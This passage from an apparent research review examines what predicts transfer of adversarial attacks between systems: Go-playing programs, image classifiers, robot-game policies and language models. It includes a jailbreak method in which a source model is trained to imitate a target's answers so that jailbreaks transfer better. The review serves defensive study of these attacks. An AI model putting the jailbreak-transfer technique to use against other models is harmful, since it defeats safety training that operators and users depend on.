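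The low rate probably understates the programs' shared weakness. When the adversary searches ahead, it assumes its opponent will move as KataGo would, but Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo often move differently. People who had learned the strategy could adapt it, and they beat both programs.

The intervals also cover only how often one adversary beats one version of one program. More games would narrow them but provide no information about other programs. If Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo were a random sample of Go programs and both were vulnerable, the exact interval for the share of vulnerable programs would run from 16% to 100%. They are not a random sample, since both learned in much the same way as KataGo. For a claim about learned systems in general, testing many targets matters more than playing many games.

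### Gradients and the complexity of the source

The most fully worked-out predictors of transfer come from classifiers. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived them from a simple approximation. Let g be the gradient of the target's loss with respect to its input, and ĝ the same gradient for the source. An attacker who can inspect only the source, and may change the input by a total length ε, moves it in the direction of ĝ. If the change is small, the target's loss rises by about

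Δℓ = ε (ĝ · g) / ‖ĝ‖ = ε S R,

where

S = ‖g‖ and R = (ĝ · g) / (‖ĝ‖ ‖g‖).

S is the size of the target's gradient, which measures how sensitive the target is to a well-aimed change. R is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, or gradient alignment. For example, let ĝ = (1, 0), g = (3, 4) and ε = 0.1. Then S is 5 and R is 0.6, so the transferred attack raises the loss by 0.3. An attack built on the target would raise it by 0.5, and the ratio of the two increases is 0.6, which equals R. R is therefore the retained damage for a very small perturbation, if the control does no damage.

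Their third predictor is how much the source's loss at a given input varies when someone retrains the source on different samples of data:

V = E[ℓ̂²] − (E[ℓ̂])²,

where ℓ̂ is the source's loss and the averages run over the training samples. If V is large, the attack may have exploited an accident of one training run.

Demontis and colleagues tested these ideas on classifiers that tell handwritten 8s from 9s, with separate sets of 5,900 images for source and target. For each learning algorithm they trained a complex version and a simpler one, kept smooth by penalising large weights or similar means. Attacks built on the simpler version transferred better on average, and the difference was statistically significant for every algorithm they could test this way. The simpler sources were still effective with a fifth of the training images. Gradient alignment correlated significantly with the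 ratio of the target's error under transferred attacks to its error under direct ones. They found similar results with a detector of malicious Android apps.

The advice to use a simple source does not always hold for poisoning attacks, which corrupt the training data. The best sources for these attacks were generally models whose complexity matched the target's. S and V can be compared only between models trained with the same algorithm, so a linear classifier with a larger S than a neural network is not necessarily more vulnerable.

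The formulas are harder to apply to policies because they assume a small change to one input. An opponent that lies on the floor makes a large change, and its effects build up over hundreds of timesteps. Gradient alignment might still predict whether a perturbation of an Atari screen transfers, but there is less reason to expect it to work for an adversarial policy. Attackers most need a prediction when the target's gradients are hidden, but Demontis and colleagues concede that nobody can measure alignment directly in that case.

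### Similar representations

Measures of similarity between two models' representations avoid gradients. One of them is centred kernel alignment (CKA), whose formula Gupta and colleagues give without the centring step. To centre the matrix K of dot products between n inputs, replace it with HKH, where

H = I − (1/n) 11ᵀ

and 1 is a column of n ones. This removes the average activation. As a predictor CKA has a mixed record, since pairs of language models with high CKA often failed to share attacks on activations.

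Angell and colleagues used a different measure for jailbreaks. They gave each model 10,000 ordinary prompts and recorded its activations four fifths of the way through its layers. They then listed each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours in that model. If G is the set of all such neighbour pairs in one model and G′ the set in the other, the similarity is

m = |G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|.

The models need not have the same number of units, because the measure depends only on which prompts are close together.

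The link that Angell and colleagues found between similarity and transfer warrants some caution. They picked the layer because it predicted transfer best. They also averaged the two directions of transfer for each pair of models, which hides the kind of asymmetry that was marked in the agent competitions. The 20 models yield only 190 distinct pairs, and each model appears in 19 of them, so one unusual model can affect many points on the graph.

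They next increased the similarity of three pairs of models from different families by training the source in each pair to imitate the target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. To preserve the source's safety training, they mixed in 5,120 of its own refusals to harmful requests. Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 in one pair and by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two. Jailbreaks that were strong on the source then worked better on the target, in all three pairs and at every threshold for "strong". New jailbreaks optimised on the retrained sources also transferred better than those optimised on the originals.

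This is stronger evidence than a correlation, and it gives an attacker a practical method that needs only ordinary answers from the target. But it doesn't fully isolate similarity as the cause. The extra refusals may have made the source harder to jailbreak. If so, only more forceful prompts would still have counted as strong against it, and those would transfer better to any target. Testing the same prompts on an unrelated third model would distinguish the two explanations, because their success rate there should not rise if similarity to the target is the cause.

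Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks succeed because of a deeper flaw in how models represent text, not merely because safety training fails on out-of-distribution prompts. If they are right, a score for unusualness would capture only part of why jailbreaks succeed.

### What an anomaly score on the source can add

The predictors differ in what they require from the target, and this largely determines who can use them.

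| Predictor | Access to the target | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the target's gradient (S) | Gradients | Larger gradients accompany greater vulnerability among classifiers trained with the same algorithm |
| Gradient alignment (R) | Gradients | Correlates with transfer between classifiers |
| Similarity of representations | Activations on ordinary inputs | Very similar language models never showed weak transfer |
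| Variability of the source's loss (V) | None | Less variable classifiers make better sources for attacks on inputs |
| Strength of the attack on the source | None | Stronger jailbreaks are more likely to transfer |
| Anomaly score on the source | None | No direct test known |

An anomaly score needs only the source and a record of its normal play. It also takes much less compute than V, which for a policy would mean repeating the whole training run several times. But an attack's score on its source is the same whatever the target, so the score can't explain why one adversarial human ruined the performance of some of Lim and Soh's robots and barely affected others. At best, it could separate attacks that transfer widely from those that hardly transfer.

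Even for that purpose, attacks that transfer must make activations more atypical than other attacks do, not just more atypical than ordinary play does.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that 20% of the attacks that beat a source also transfer to some target, that 90% of the transferable attacks cause atypical activations, and that 85% of the non-transferable ones do too. Out of 1,000 attacks, 200 are transferable and 180 of those cause atypical activations. Of the 800 others, 680 do. The chance that an attack transfers, given that it causes atypical activations, is

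180 / (180 + 680) = 0.209.

Observing the atypical activations has raised the probability from 20% to about 21%.

Now suppose that only 30% of the non-transferable attacks cause atypical activations. There are then 240 of them instead of 680, and the probability becomes

180 / (180 + 240) = 0.429.

Observing atypical activations has more than doubled the probability that an attack transfers, although the attacks that do transfer look the same in both cases. The cases differ in how often atypical activations occur among attacks that don't transfer, and that rate can't be estimated from a report on a single striking attack.

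Nobody has measured how often attacks that work on only one system produce atypical activations, but the rate may be high. In the robot games, even random opponents produced atypical activations, so attacks that work on only one robot probably do too. A graded score could predict transfer better than a yes-or-no verdict if the most atypical attacks are also the ones that transfer most.

Zhang and colleagues' comparison of four world-model agents provides a little evidence against this. One of their five attack objectives, dynamics consistency, maximises the gap between the internal state the agent infers from the current frame and the state it had predicted from earlier frames. That gap is a kind of anomaly score, since it measures how unexpected the frame is. This objective had the weakest average transfer of the five.

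It was also rarely the most damaging attack on the agent it was built on, ranking first in only four of 80 combinations of agent and task. The two objectives that transferred best ranked first most often. How much each attack damaged its source agent could therefore explain the whole pattern. Zhang and colleagues did not report the size of the gap under the other four attacks, so those attacks may have produced large gaps too.

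### A direct test

A limited search of preprints found no reinforcement learning study that tests whether an anomaly score on the source system predicts transfer, though one could exist. The closest studies do part of this. Wang and Liu compared transferred attacks with unfamiliar random changes but did not score individual attacks. Peng and colleagues had not yet tested their adversaries on victims trained with other algorithms.

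The test needs many attacks whose anomaly scores vary widely. If every attack makes the source's activations extremely atypical, the score can't separate attacks that transfer from those that don't. The penalty on atypical activations proposed earlier for white-box adversaries would help vary the scores. One possible design for the robot games has five steps.

1. Train ten victims from scratch in each of three games, with two network sizes and five random seeds per size.
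2. Train 20 adversaries against each victim, half with the usual reward and half with various penalties on atypical activations. This gives 600 attacks.
3. Score each attack on its source, using only the timesteps before the victim loses its balance or misses the ball. Express the score relative to unfamiliar normal opponents of the same victim, because likelihoods from different networks have no common scale.
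4. Play each adversary 100 times against each of the other nine victims in its game, for 5,400 transfer rates.
5. Play control opponents against the same victims.

Gleave and colleagues needed eight hours on four processor cores to train each adversary. At that rate, the 600 attacks would take 19,200 core-hours, or about twelve and a half days on a 64-core machine. Training the victims would take more compute, since each victim in their study trained for at least 34 times as many timesteps as an adversary.

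Random and motionless opponents are the obvious controls, but it would be more informative to also include opponents trained to make a victim's activations as atypical as possible, with no reward for winning. If these opponents beat other victims about as often as adversaries with the same anomaly score do, causing atypical activations would seem to be enough for an attack to transfer. If they cause equally atypical activations but usually lose, transfer depends on something that opponents learn only when they are trained to win.

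The main analysis should ask whether the score helps once the attack's strength on its source is known. Let p_ij be the probability that attack i beats target j. A suitable model is

log(p_ij / (1 − p_ij)) = a + b · strength_i + c · anomaly_i + u_j + v_s(i),

where u_j allows some targets to be easier to beat in general and v_s(i) allows some sources to produce better attacks. The coefficient c measures what the anomaly score adds when two attacks are equally strong on the source. A value near zero would mean that the score is no help to someone who already knows how well the attack works there.

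This comparison can go wrong if the estimates of strength are rough. Suppose two adversaries each win 95 of 100 matches against their source, but one would win 99% in the long run and the other 91%. If the stronger one also produces more atypical activations, the anomaly score will seem to predict transfer only because it reflects a difference in strength that the measured win rates don't show. The experimenter should therefore play many more matches against the source, and leave out games in which nearly every adversary always wins.

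The 5,400 transfer rates are also not fully independent, because they come from only 30 victims. A fair test would fit the model on attacks among some of the victims, then predict the transfer rates among the others. The test would support the score only if adding it made those predictions more accurate.

The number of attacks limits how small an effect the test could detect. Distinguishing the rates of 90% and 85% in the invented example with reasonable reliability would take nearly 700 transferable attacks and as many non-transferable ones, even if all of them were independent. Distinguishing 90% from 30% would take only a few dozen attacks. A test with 600 attacks could therefore miss a small effect, but an effect that small would hardly change anyone's estimate of whether an attack transfers.

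These matches measure only zero-shot transfer. To look for a shared weakness, the experimenter could continue training some of the failed adversaries against the new target and record how many timesteps they need before they start to win. An adversary that learned to exploit a similar weakness should need fewer timesteps than one trained from scratch. Part of this advantage would come from already knowing how to control its body, so the comparison should include an ordinary opponent that has the same skills but has never learned to exploit a victim.

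World-model agents would allow an easier pilot study, because they already compute a predicted and an inferred state for every frame, and Zhang and colleagues have released their code. Their transfer test covered only one task. Repeating it on all 20 of their tasks, with five objectives and four agents, would give 400 sets of perturbations and 1,200 transfer results. An experimenter could compare each result with the surprise that the same perturbations caused in the source agent.
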